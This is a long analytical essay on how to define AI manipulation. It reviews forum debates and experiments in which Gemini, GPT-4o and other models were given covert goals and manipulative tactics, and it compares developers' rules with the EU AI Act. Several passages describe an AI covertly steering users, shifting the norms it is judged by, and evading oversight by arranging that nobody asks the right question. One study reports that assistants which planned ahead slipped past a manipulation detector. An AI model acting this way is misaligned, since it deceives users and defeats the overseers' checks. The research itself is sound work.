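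Harms admits that the measure is a bad choice because it discourages changes that people would welcome on reflection. He uses it only because he doesn't know a better one. Byrnes thinks the measure is even worse than Harms says, because plain facts can change what people want.

Harms replied that he meant a person's terminal values, which are the things she wants for their own sake, and not her plans for getting them. An AI system could tell her that a shop was closed, which would stop her wanting to go there but leave her terminal values the same. It shouldn't change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that his objection might be overstated, though he still has no idea how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies, whose motives would loosely resemble human ones.

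The distinction does keep ordinary factual help from counting as manipulation, but the pig example shows how hard it is to apply. If the woman has always cared about suffering and didn't know how much pigs suffer, the stories correct a mistake and change only her plans. But if caring about pigs is a separate value, the same stories change what she wants for its own sake. To tell which happened, an observer would have to know how her values fit together, and she may not know that herself.

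A commenter noticed that the comparison could also stop an AI system from protecting someone against a manipulative cult. If the system did nothing, the cult would change her values, so preserving them would count as a departure. Harms agreed, and added that she might replace an idle AI with one that changed her values, which would give the first system a reason to do what its replacement would have done. He suggested comparing her with how she would be if the system stopped for only a moment, which makes both problems smaller. But a system that changed her values very gradually might then score well at every moment.

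One could ask what she would conclude if she had unlimited time to think in good conditions, instead of how she would be without the AI. Influence would then count as counsel if it moved her towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moved her away from them. This resembles the ideal baseline for measuring preference shifts in recommender systems.

Byrnes considers this worth exploring but has several doubts. Someone who thought for ever might go mad. People might not all arrive at true beliefs, and different starting points might lead to different conclusions. He also doesn't know how to train an AI system to care about anything so abstract.

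A simpler objection is that the smoker would probably decide to quit if he thought about it for long enough. The assistant that frightens him with exaggerated risks is pushing him towards that decision, so the test would classify its exaggeration as counsel. Like a harm condition, the test depends on the outcome and leaves out how the assistant brought it about.

### An AI with no stake in the conclusion

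Perhaps an AI system could give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. An earlier version of this idea appears in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He found that a system that learns its values from people can have a motive to manipulate the learning, because its current values may conflict with the ones it is about to learn, and he described an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem. Klenk objects to almost the opposite kind of indifference, in which the manipulator doesn't care about reasons.

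Byrnes thinks the proposal fits people's intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants advanced AI to explain difficult truths, including how to make AI safe. Nobody can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where people are confused and looks for a clearer way to explain. Beliefs and desires are so entangled that a system trying this hard to change someone's beliefs would also shape her desires.

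One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to accept any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument but dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would do nothing more. Another commenter would let the AI influence people's beliefs only on questions they had asked it about, and the AI would not consider what they might do as a result. If it thought a different question mattered more, it could leave an open note explaining why.

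This seems the most promising of the proposals, because it allows the tutor to care whether the pupil understands algebra but forbids the salesman to care which option the woman chooses. It also improves on a test that measures only the accuracy of her beliefs, since showing her results for B alone would not give her a full understanding of the evidence. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a full understanding. An adviser who has an hour with the billionaire can't explain every consideration that bears on charity, and what he leaves out may determine where the money goes.

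### Leaving the line to human judgement

If no exact definition works, an AI system could learn from examples how people judge different kinds of influence, and then avoid the kinds they object to. Byrnes calls this giving up on a True Name, and expects people who work on language models to see it as the obvious solution. A commenter defended it, arguing that the line between help and manipulation is a judgement call that people can make. The results wouldn't be perfect, but people would probably like them.

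Harms leans the same way in practice. He trusts people to spot a problem in a concrete case more than he trusts any equation. He would begin with a narrow set of familiar tasks, try to identify everything that would count as manipulation within them, and train the system to be passive everywhere else until experiments justified giving it more freedom. One worry is that the examples would reflect several different ideas of manipulation, and how the system combined them would be a matter of luck.

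This approach uses values, but they needn't be the developer's. It also handles the test cases fairly easily, since most people shown the fund conversation and the algebra lesson would probably object only to the first, whatever definition they preferred. But the experiments on nudges found that people's judgements of a technique depend partly on whether they like its aim.

The more serious worry is that an AI system could change the judgements it is supposed to follow. People's answers can change a lot under very little pressure, even when nobody lies to them or argues with them. According to *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, 36% of Americans in 1950 agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, but 73% agreed when the survey asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union first.

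An AI system that asks people for their judgements may also be shaping those judgements, and its own records might not show this. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. Someone can visit the coin in an hour and wants to predict which side will be up in two hours. Her best prediction is the side she last saw. That remains true if she turns the coin over during her visit, but she is then choosing the result rather than discovering it. Similarly, a system that had talked people into an opinion could predict that opinion perfectly.

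Byrnes fears that this would happen slowly. An AI system that wanted both a certain future and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted that future. The commenter who trusted human judgement replied that people could instruct the system to report anything they might consider manipulative. A system fond of pink ponies, for example, would have to admit that it kept describing futures with ponies in them, and people could tell it to stop. Another commenter objected that a clever system might arrange things so that nobody asked the right question, or so that its honest answers sounded harmless. The safeguard therefore depends on the system wanting to follow the instruction more than it wants its preferred future.

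Asking people in advance whether they accept an influence is better than asking them afterwards, because someone who has been brainwashed will usually be glad of it. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the change it would make in them. But some people who agree beforehand to let a therapist influence them later feel manipulated, so agreement in advance doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulative either.

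A commenter on Byrnes's post described a more elaborate safeguard, from the Alignment Research Center. Before taking an action, an AI system would consider how the person might turn out under each action available to it, and check whether these possible future selves would on the whole approve. Suppose it could show her an advertisement so persuasive that she would want to fill the world with paperclips. The self who saw the advertisement would approve, but the many who hadn't seen it would be horrified, so the system wouldn't show it.

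That protects her against a change that only one possible self would endorse. It helps less when reasonable paths lead to different values. In the commenter's example, a single experience would make someone care more about cats, and nothing available would make him care more about dogs. If the selves who have that experience count as much as the selves who don't, the system should move him about halfway toward caring more about cats. The answer depends on these weights, and somebody has to choose them.

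A developer could avoid all this by using people's current judgements as a fixed standard that no AI system could shift. But then the system would keep applying that standard after people had found good reasons to change it. If the developer keeps updating the judgements, the system may have influenced some of the new ones. Someone who has used the companion app for a year may find its farewells touching, while a stranger who reads them sees a guilt trip, so the developer has to decide whose judgement to use.

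## What experiments show about manipulative technique and harm

If manipulative techniques reliably harmed people, a definition would have little practical need to mention harm, because a developer who trained a model to stop using the techniques would also prevent the harm. Several recent experiments bear on whether technique and harm occur together, but most of the research teams decided what would count as manipulative or harmful before they collected data.

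### Process harm and outcome harm

The largest of these is Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people, which Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026. Its definition of manipulation comes from a 2024 paper by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which sets three conditions for calling an AI system's output manipulative. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does, it must do this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it must be likely to damage that person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

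On this view, rational persuasion involves no process harm, unlike manipulation, but it can still lead to outcome harm. Someone might give a babysitter excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Outcome harm also varies from person to person. An assistant that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

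El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to process harm, partly because they think people widely agree that it is bad but often dispute whether an outcome is. They also expect reducing manipulation to have a "double impact" by reducing bad outcomes too, since people whose judgement has suffered are more likely to choose badly.

This is an empirical claim, and if it is true, the choice of definition matters less. Akbulut and colleagues hoped to find out whether a model's use of manipulative cues predicts its effect on people. But they use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, and they assign process harm to every case. Under that definition, no experiment could show that manipulation was harmless, only that it had no harmful outcome.

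### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

The nine studies covered three subjects in each of three countries. Participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, or chose between two investment funds or two health supplements. They marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read arguments on a set of cards, while the rest discussed the question with Gemini for at least five turns each.

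The cards and the model both favoured one side. In some conversations, the researchers gave Gemini a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose the policy, and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the others, they gave it the covert goal but no cues to use, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Participants then marked their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking money on their investments, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

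The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group of people
- making the target doubt the people and institutions around her
- making the target doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used a language model to search the public policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance and health conversations because they had checked the language model's accuracy only on public policy.

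The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. People who "switched sides" began on the opposite side from the model or the cards and crossed the midpoint. People who "strengthened" their view began in the middle or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The last measure is the share who put bonus money behind their choice.

| Subject and measure | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
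|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

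On public policy, Gemini used cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but it changed hardly any more minds. The differences between conversations with and without the instructions were small enough to be due to chance. Both kinds of conversation changed more views than the cards did, though neither clearly increased donations.

In finance, though, the instruction to use cues led more people to strengthen their view. In health, it led more people to switch sides, while the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so the extra influence may have come from the cues or from something else about how Gemini behaved under those instructions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues doesn't consistently predict success. Their data support this, but the direct evidence comes only from the public policy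 conversations.

They also checked whether particular cues were correlated with changes of view. Conversations in which Gemini maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant were more likely to end with a change in the direction it was pushing. Conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end that way, perhaps because such appeals put people off, or perhaps because Gemini used them when someone was already resisting. These correlations are exploratory, since the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. The researchers also corrected this part of the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

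The effects also varied by country. On public policy and health, participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to sign petitions or commit money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A developer who measured only beliefs would have missed this difference in behavior.

### Changing someone's mind and harming her

Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm because they couldn't ethically cause participants real harm. But the measure includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. Gemini also promoted the steadier fund to some participants and the riskier one to others, and the measure counts shifts towards either, though nobody had established that either fund was the wrong choice.

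The four test cases show what the two measures would miss. The assistant that exaggerates the dangers of smoking appeals to fear, and the smoker quits, so the measures would count him as harmed in both process and outcome although he is healthier. The algebra tutor uses none of the eight cues but changes many of the pupil's beliefs, so it would score highly on the proxy for outcome harm. The assistant that sells the worse fund with carefully selected facts might also use none of the cues, so counting them would miss it. The companion app's guilt-inducing farewells would be easy to detect, but the proxy would record only that users stayed, not whether staying was bad for them.

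The cards pose a difficulty because they were cherry-picked too, and El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the ways AI systems can influence people by altering how they see a choice. In the finance study, the cards gave participants three arguments for one fund and three against the other. In the public policy study, the researchers presented the cards as summaries of opinions from top search results.

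All three groups were therefore exposed to one-sided material, and nobody talked to a model that disclosed which side it was arguing for. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could say that Gemini manipulated people in both kinds of conversation, because its goal was hidden in both. On that definition, it isn't surprising that the two had similar effects on the topic of public policy. Only someone who identifies manipulation by cues would say that one group was manipulated much more than the other.

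The study therefore doesn't test the "double impact". A test would have to compare the quality of people's decisions, not how often they changed them, because a cue might change no more minds than a good reason does and still lead to worse choices. Researchers could, for example, offer funds with known costs and risks, and find out whether people a model persuaded with cues chose worse funds than people it persuaded with an open and balanced argument.

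### When researchers choose the harmful option

Other researchers have come closer to measuring harm by deciding in advance which choices are bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine making purchases or dealing with emotional problems such as a conflict. For each situation, they labeled one of four options best and the other three harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful responses to emotional problems were disengaging, venting and blaming oneself.

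Each participant talked to one of three assistants. The first tried to help the participant, the second had a hidden goal of steering the participant to a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Assistant | Purchases: to a harmful option | Purchases: to the best option | Emotional problems: to a harmful option | Emotional problems: to the best option |
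|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the assistant with only a hidden goal, but the difference between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures.

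Adding psychological tactics to the hidden goal didn't lead any more people to harmful options. Gemini's results on public policy were similar, in that the hidden goal was enough. The experiment shows that giving a model a list of tactics added little to what it already did. It doesn't show that technique is irrelevant, because an assistant with only a hidden goal can still use manipulative techniques without being given them, as Gemini did. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so part of the gap between the helpful assistant and the others reflects how much the helpful one improved people's choices.

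The harm in this experiment came from the goal the researchers chose. The same assistant, told to steer people covertly to the best option, might have been just as persuasive and left them better off. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system with a bad goal can lead people to bad choices. But it can't show whether manipulative methods tend to have bad results, because every successful attempt had a bad result by design.

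The study also depends on the researchers' view of what is good for people. Most people would agree that paying for a product that doesn't exist is bad, but they might disagree about whether someone who vents after an argument has made a harmful choice, especially if she feels better and then calls her brother to make up.

### Separating the goal from the method

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user depend on it. In others, it had a hidden incentive that the researchers considered prosocial, such as supporting the user's wellbeing. Some participants talked to a version with no hidden incentive.

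This design follows from the researchers' taxonomy, PUPPET, which identifies manipulation before evaluating it. An assistant that covertly steers someone for her own good can therefore be manipulating her. Under the taxonomy, whether this is wrong depends on whether she benefits, how vulnerable she is, whether she can reverse what she does as a result, and how much power each side has. The researchers also point out that an influence can benefit society and still override someone's carefully considered choice.

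The researchers still decided which incentives were harmful, and they measured changes in belief. For example, someone who told the model she was lonely rated how much she agreed that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. If she agreed more strongly afterwards, the model might have led her towards dependence, or she might have learned something true. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking to AI companions reduced loneliness.

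The researchers then used GPT-4o to apply existing tests for manipulation and persuasion to every conversation, and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Eight of the nine scores were almost uncorrelated with belief change, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the model was overall, had a correlation of 0.137. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to predict each person's new belief from the conversation and their original belief, the predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual ones.

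So finding the language these tests look for, or not finding it, doesn't establish whether a conversation changed anyone's mind. The researchers note that the tests may still identify manipulative or deceptive language, as their designers intended. Developers who want to know how much a model affects people need a different test, and to know whether it harms them, they also need a measure of harm.

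*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides some evidence that hiding an influence makes it more effective. In this follow-up, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled the model's manipulative tactics, explained how each might work on them and revealed the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw no labels.

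That is a large effect, but the model hiding its aim may not explain all of it. The labels revealed what the model was trying to do, but also warned people that it was manipulative and might harm them. Such a warning might make people resist honest advice too. Testing labels that neutrally describe the model's aim, or putting the same warnings on a model that gives good advice, would help separate the two explanations.

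### Simulated users and automatic judges

Experiments on thousands of people are expensive, so many researchers test models on dialogues written by other models. One example is *ChatbotManip*, a dataset that Jack Contro and colleagues released in 2025. It covers eight manipulation strategies in four kinds of everyday interaction, according to *CogManip*. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports that it contains 553 generated dialogues, and that Contro and colleagues found that chatbots often manipulate even when their instructions seem harmless. Since the users weren't real, the dataset can show which strategies a chatbot attempts, but not whether they would change anyone's mind or harm anyone.

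*CogManip* goes further and tries to measure the effect on a simulated user. It tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, giving each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user, and another version of GPT-4o judged the conversation. The judge scored each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, then scored how well the user had resisted from 0 to 1.

The correlation between the manipulation scores and the resistance scores was −0.89. This may be weaker evidence that manipulation works than it appears, because the researchers had told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant touched on one of its weaknesses. The correlation may reflect those instructions more than how people respond to manipulation. The same judge also supplied both scores, and a judge that thought a conversation was highly manipulative might well conclude that the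 user had given way.

The judge's instructions also used a very broad concept of manipulation. Even one extra sentence of empathy could count if the assistant's private reasoning showed that the sentence had a purpose, and the judge was told not to give a score of zero lightly. By this standard, a doctor who planned to reassure a frightened patient before explaining an operation would score above zero.

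Even so, some strategies weren't linked to weaker resistance, including two of the three most common. Pretending to share the user's goals had no clear relation to resistance, and posing as neutral while steering the user was linked to slightly more resistance.

A smaller simulation suggests why counting obvious tactics can mislead. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told some assistants to steer simulated users towards poor decisions, and let some of these assistants plan their approach beforehand. The assistants that planned looked less manipulative to an automatic detector, but the simulated users gave in to them more often. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict what the user wanted, and the user pushed back.

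When the detector answered yes or no, it missed 73% of the malicious assistants on average, though it almost never flagged a harmless one. When it instead gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers treated low scores as suspicious, it missed 20%. But simulated users may not behave like real people, and the researchers again decided what counted as a poor decision.

### How far labellers agree

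A descriptive definition is supposed to let people who disagree about morality agree about which messages are manipulative. Whether it does depends partly on how specific it is. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, sorted companion apps' replies to a user's goodbye into six categories, such as suggesting that she is leaving too soon or acting as though she hadn't said it. Two of the researchers coded the replies, and their agreement for each app was between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

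The two coders had helped to devise the categories, so they were more likely to agree than strangers would be. Agreement about which category a message belonged to also would not show that everything in the category was manipulation. "You're leaving already?" counts as emotional manipulation under this scheme, but a host might say it to a dinner guest and mean only that she had enjoyed the evening.

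Agreement was much lower in Google DeepMind's study. On clear examples, the language model that counted the cues matched experts' judgements about 95% of the time. Akbulut and colleagues then tested it on responses that an earlier version had flagged, many of them borderline, and it matched ordinary people's judgements only 57% of the time. When experts labelled a small number of these harder responses, their agreement was 0.15 with the language model and −0.046 with the ordinary people. Chance would produce a score of about 0, so the experts and the ordinary people agreed no more than if they had been guessing.

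The borderline cases produce more disagreement than a typical set of conversations would. But a definition of manipulation matters most in borderline cases, and the written definitions of the cues leave a lot to judgement. For example, an appeal to fear must arouse "excessive" negative emotion, and scapegoating means blaming someone "unfairly". Two people could disagree about whether a warning about facial recognition is an appeal to fear because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

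The definition of an appeal to guilt has the opposite problem, because it covers any attempt to make someone feel that she has acted wrongly, whether or not she has. So it would cover the friend who made a man feel guilty enough to repay his sister. Limiting the definition to undeserved guilt would exclude that case, but the labellers would then have to decide what the man owed her.

*CogManip* trained 14 people in its 15 strategies and had two of them score each of 1,680 conversations. The totals could range from 0 to 150. Some labellers gave scores from 0 to 120, and even people who scored the same conversations used the scale differently. After adjustment for these habits, the correlation between the human scores and the automatic judge's was 0.459. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The two sets of scores are related, but one accounts for only about a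 fifth of the variation in the other.

These results weaken one of El-Sayed and colleagues' reasons for focusing on process harm. People may well agree that it is wrong to undermine someone's judgement and still disagree about which messages do so. It may sometimes be easier to agree that a retired couple lost their savings than on whether their adviser's tone was too urgent.

### What ordinary people notice

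People also seem to react more to how crude an influence is than to how much it affects them. In the companion-app experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the needy plea kept people for 42 seconds. A message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm kept them for 63 seconds on average, and one that said only that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept them for 98.

In a sample of the replies, about 33% were negative after the grabbed arm and 21% after the plea, but only 4% after the promise of one more thing. Many people replied just to be polite, and three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, people rated these tactics as manipulative and said they would be more likely to abandon the app. Needy or coercive messages provoked the strongest reactions. A company that relied on complaints to decide which messages to remove might therefore drop its guilt trips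 and keep the messages that hold people longest.

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were not very suspicious of the assistant. Among those making purchases, 87% found the assistant with a hidden goal helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs that it had its own motive, compared with 29% when it also had a list of psychological tactics. The tactics made people more suspicious without leading more of them to harmful options. In Google DeepMind's public policy conversations, people's average rating of how balanced Gemini was fell only from 3.7 to 3.5 out of 5 when it was instructed to manipulate them.

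Neither these experiments nor Willemsen and Reuter's study of the word "manipulative" tested whether people think an influence can be manipulation if it does its target good. To test this directly, researchers could describe the assistant that exaggerates the risks of smoking and vary the ending. Some readers would learn that the smoker quit and lived longer, and others that he despaired and stopped seeing his doctor. If both groups were equally likely to say that the assistant had manipulated him, that would be good evidence that harm isn't part of what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation". The researchers would also need to ask separately whether the assistant was right to do it, because people's approval of the aim might affect their answers, as with nudges.

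## Different definitions for research, model rules and law

An experiment of that kind could show whether harm is part of the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", but it wouldn't settle how a parliament or an AI company should use the word. Lawmakers might reasonably ban only manipulation that does serious damage, even if everyone agreed that the assistant had manipulated the smoker. Research, model rules and law may therefore need different definitions.

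Medicine offers a precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid, although they disagree about which influences are manipulative. A hospital checking whether a patient consented doesn't need a definition that includes harm, because a surgeon who tricked her into an operation didn't have her consent even if the operation cured her. But a court deciding her compensation would have to ask how much the trick harmed her.

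### Starting from the complaint

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition of manipulation refers to the target's self-interest. Barnhill later suggested, in *How Philosophy Might Contribute to the Practical Ethics of Online Manipulation* (2022), that practical ethics can often do without a definition. The paper recommends finding the feature of an influence that led people to call it manipulation, and then asking whether that feature is objectionable.

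The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows how this can help. According to Sunstein, the company obtained data about some 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that also collected data about participants' friends. A former employee said the firm used what it knew about people to "target their inner demons". This was objectionable in at least two ways. The company took data about friends without their consent, which would be wrong even if it had never sent anyone an advertisement. It also set out to play on people's fears, and that would be troubling even if everyone had shared their data willingly. A privacy law could stop the data collection but do little to prevent companies from exploiting people's fears.

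The method also simplifies the fund case. A developer can ask whether an assistant that gives financial advice may leave out a risk it knows about. The answer is fairly obvious, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether the assistant manipulated the woman. Gibert, too, would expect developers to make a lot of progress without a definition.

But Barnhill's method starts from a complaint, and the companion-app experiments showed that the tactics that affect people most don't always draw the most complaints. Developers also have to write rules before anyone complains. If a rule bans only guilt trips and false urgency, software that searches for whatever keeps people talking will probably end up using a tactic the rule doesn't mention. A general word like "manipulation" can cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet, which is a reason to define it after all.

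### A definition for a legal right

Sunstein defines manipulation but doubts that "a single definition will exhaust the territory". *Manipulation* offers two quite different accounts, and the definitions in its first chapter are meant to cover only a set of important cases. That suits the purpose of the book, which proposes a right against manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Sunstein applies this right to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and "sludge", which means deliberately making something, such as cancelling a subscription, harder than it needs to be.

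A legal right doesn't have to cover everything people call manipulation. In one of Sunstein's examples, a father presses his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising her and the chance that he won't live much longer. In another, a hotel advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and leaves out compulsory fees of $90. Many people would call both manipulative, but hardly anyone wants a court to deal with the father. A law could require businesses to include compulsory fees in advertised prices, and a judge could apply it to the hotel without deciding whether leaving them out was manipulation.

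Sunstein's earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), recommended starting with bans on particular practices, because a general legal right not to be manipulated could easily be too vague or too broad. The comparison with theft suggests which practices to ban first. Sunstein observes that liars and deceivers often try to take someone's money, time or vote without consent, and the hotel gets its $90 in roughly this way. But the comparison doesn't settle every case, since the father is also after his daughter's time.

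Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it, but he also expects his definitions to contain something like an account of why it is presumptively wrong. These aims are compatible because a court could check the conditions in a definition without making a moral judgement, even if Sunstein chose them for moral reasons. But a researcher who wanted to count how often a chatbot plays on people's feelings would have little reason to choose the same conditions.

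### What developers' rules cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to manipulation in documents they publish about their models, and they use the word for different jobs.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its section on honesty lists "Non-manipulative" among the properties Anthropic wants Claude to have (noted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to their feelings or interests where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Accuracy and relevance are standards of reasoning much like Noggle's, while the ban on exploiting weaknesses identifies manipulation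 by its mechanism. The rule doesn't require harm or wrongness, so it applies even when manipulation would do someone good.

A model that followed this rule would give the smoker the real figures, which are frightening enough, without exaggerating them for his own good. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The rule on manipulation may not be enough in the fund case, because every fact the assistant mentions is evidence. But the rule against deception covers that case, since it includes false impressions that come from selective emphasis.

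The constitution also lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict its help, but forbids them to have it manipulate users against the users' own interests. This wording adds a harm condition, which on its own might let a stop-smoking clinic instruct Claude to exaggerate, although the honesty rules would still forbid that.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), treats manipulation partly as something other people might use its models for. One of the commitments it calls red lines is not to allow OpenAI's models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The commitment describes how manipulation might reach people but doesn't define it. An assistant that exaggerated the risks of smoking to every smoker who asked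 would be doing so at scale, but whether it crossed the red line would depend on whether well-meant exaggeration is manipulation. The February 2025 version also had a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That rule wouldn't apply to the four test cases, because none of them involves politics.

The 2026 revision adds a more useful standard by making human agency one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Like Anthropic's rule, it concerns how people reason and decide, and it doesn't mention harm or wrongness. It also requires more than a ban on manipulation would, since an assistant that refused to discuss smoking would avoid manipulating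 the smoker but wouldn't help him understand anything.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it wants a model to raise things a user might later regret, such as sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Frightening the smoker into quitting with an exaggerated warning might count as counsel under a test based on ideal reflection, but not under OpenAI's wording, because he hasn't decided to quit yet.

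OpenAI also has a general reason to keep wrongness out of its rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, from its own rules down to developers' and users' instructions, even when some people disagree with the result. A rule against "wrongful influence" would leave the model to decide which influences were wrong.

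If a rule doesn't define manipulation, readers and models have to get the word's meaning from somewhere else. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Spec includes examples of answers that follow its rules and answers that break them. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. An example about a swindler, for instance, wouldn't help with an assistant that exaggerates for the smoker's own good. Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's rules prohibited this.

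The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names levels of ability at which the company should take extra precautions, rather than rules for a model to follow. A model reaches the level for "harmful manipulation" if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Manipulating a single smoker or investor falls far below this threshold. By contrast, when the company's researchers tested Gemini, they counted every appeal to guilt or fear they could find.

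The table shows what each text would require in the four cases.

| Text | What it refers to | Smoker | Fund | Tutor | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's honesty rules | A standard of reasoning and a mechanism | Give the real risks | Mention the drawbacks too | Teach | Say goodbye without the guilt trip |
| OpenAI's red line | How manipulation reaches people | Unclear | Unclear | Teach | Unclear |
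| OpenAI's agency value | A standard of reasoning and choice | Give the real risks | Mention the drawbacks too | Teach | Say goodbye without the guilt trip |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | An ability and expected harm | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless severe harm is likely |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It bans them only if the resulting decision also causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the target or somebody else. Since "manipulative" describes only the technique, the Act doesn't make manipulation harmful by definition. A lawyer could say that the assistant manipulated the smoker but that Article 5 doesn't forbid it, because he came to no harm. The tutor doesn't use any of these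 techniques, so Article 5 doesn't apply, whether or not the pupil is harmed.

### Using a definition for the wrong job

A morally neutral definition suits research better than model rules. A research project can safely use "manipulation" for every deliberate change in people's beliefs, but an AI tutor trained to avoid all such changes couldn't teach algebra. A slightly narrower definition, such as any appeal to emotion meant to affect a choice, would allow the algebra lesson but stop a model from truthfully telling a smoker how people die of lung cancer.

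Such a rule might also affect behaviour it was never meant to cover. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often changes the model's broader understanding of itself. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A model trained to avoid all influence might similarly learn never to tell people they are mistaken.

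A definition can be good for research and bad as a ban. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them it influences the user in a way that nearly everyone would object to. A broad definition covers all 1,000, along with 50,000 harmless conversations. A narrow one covers only 400 of the objectionable conversations, along with 1,000 harmless ones.

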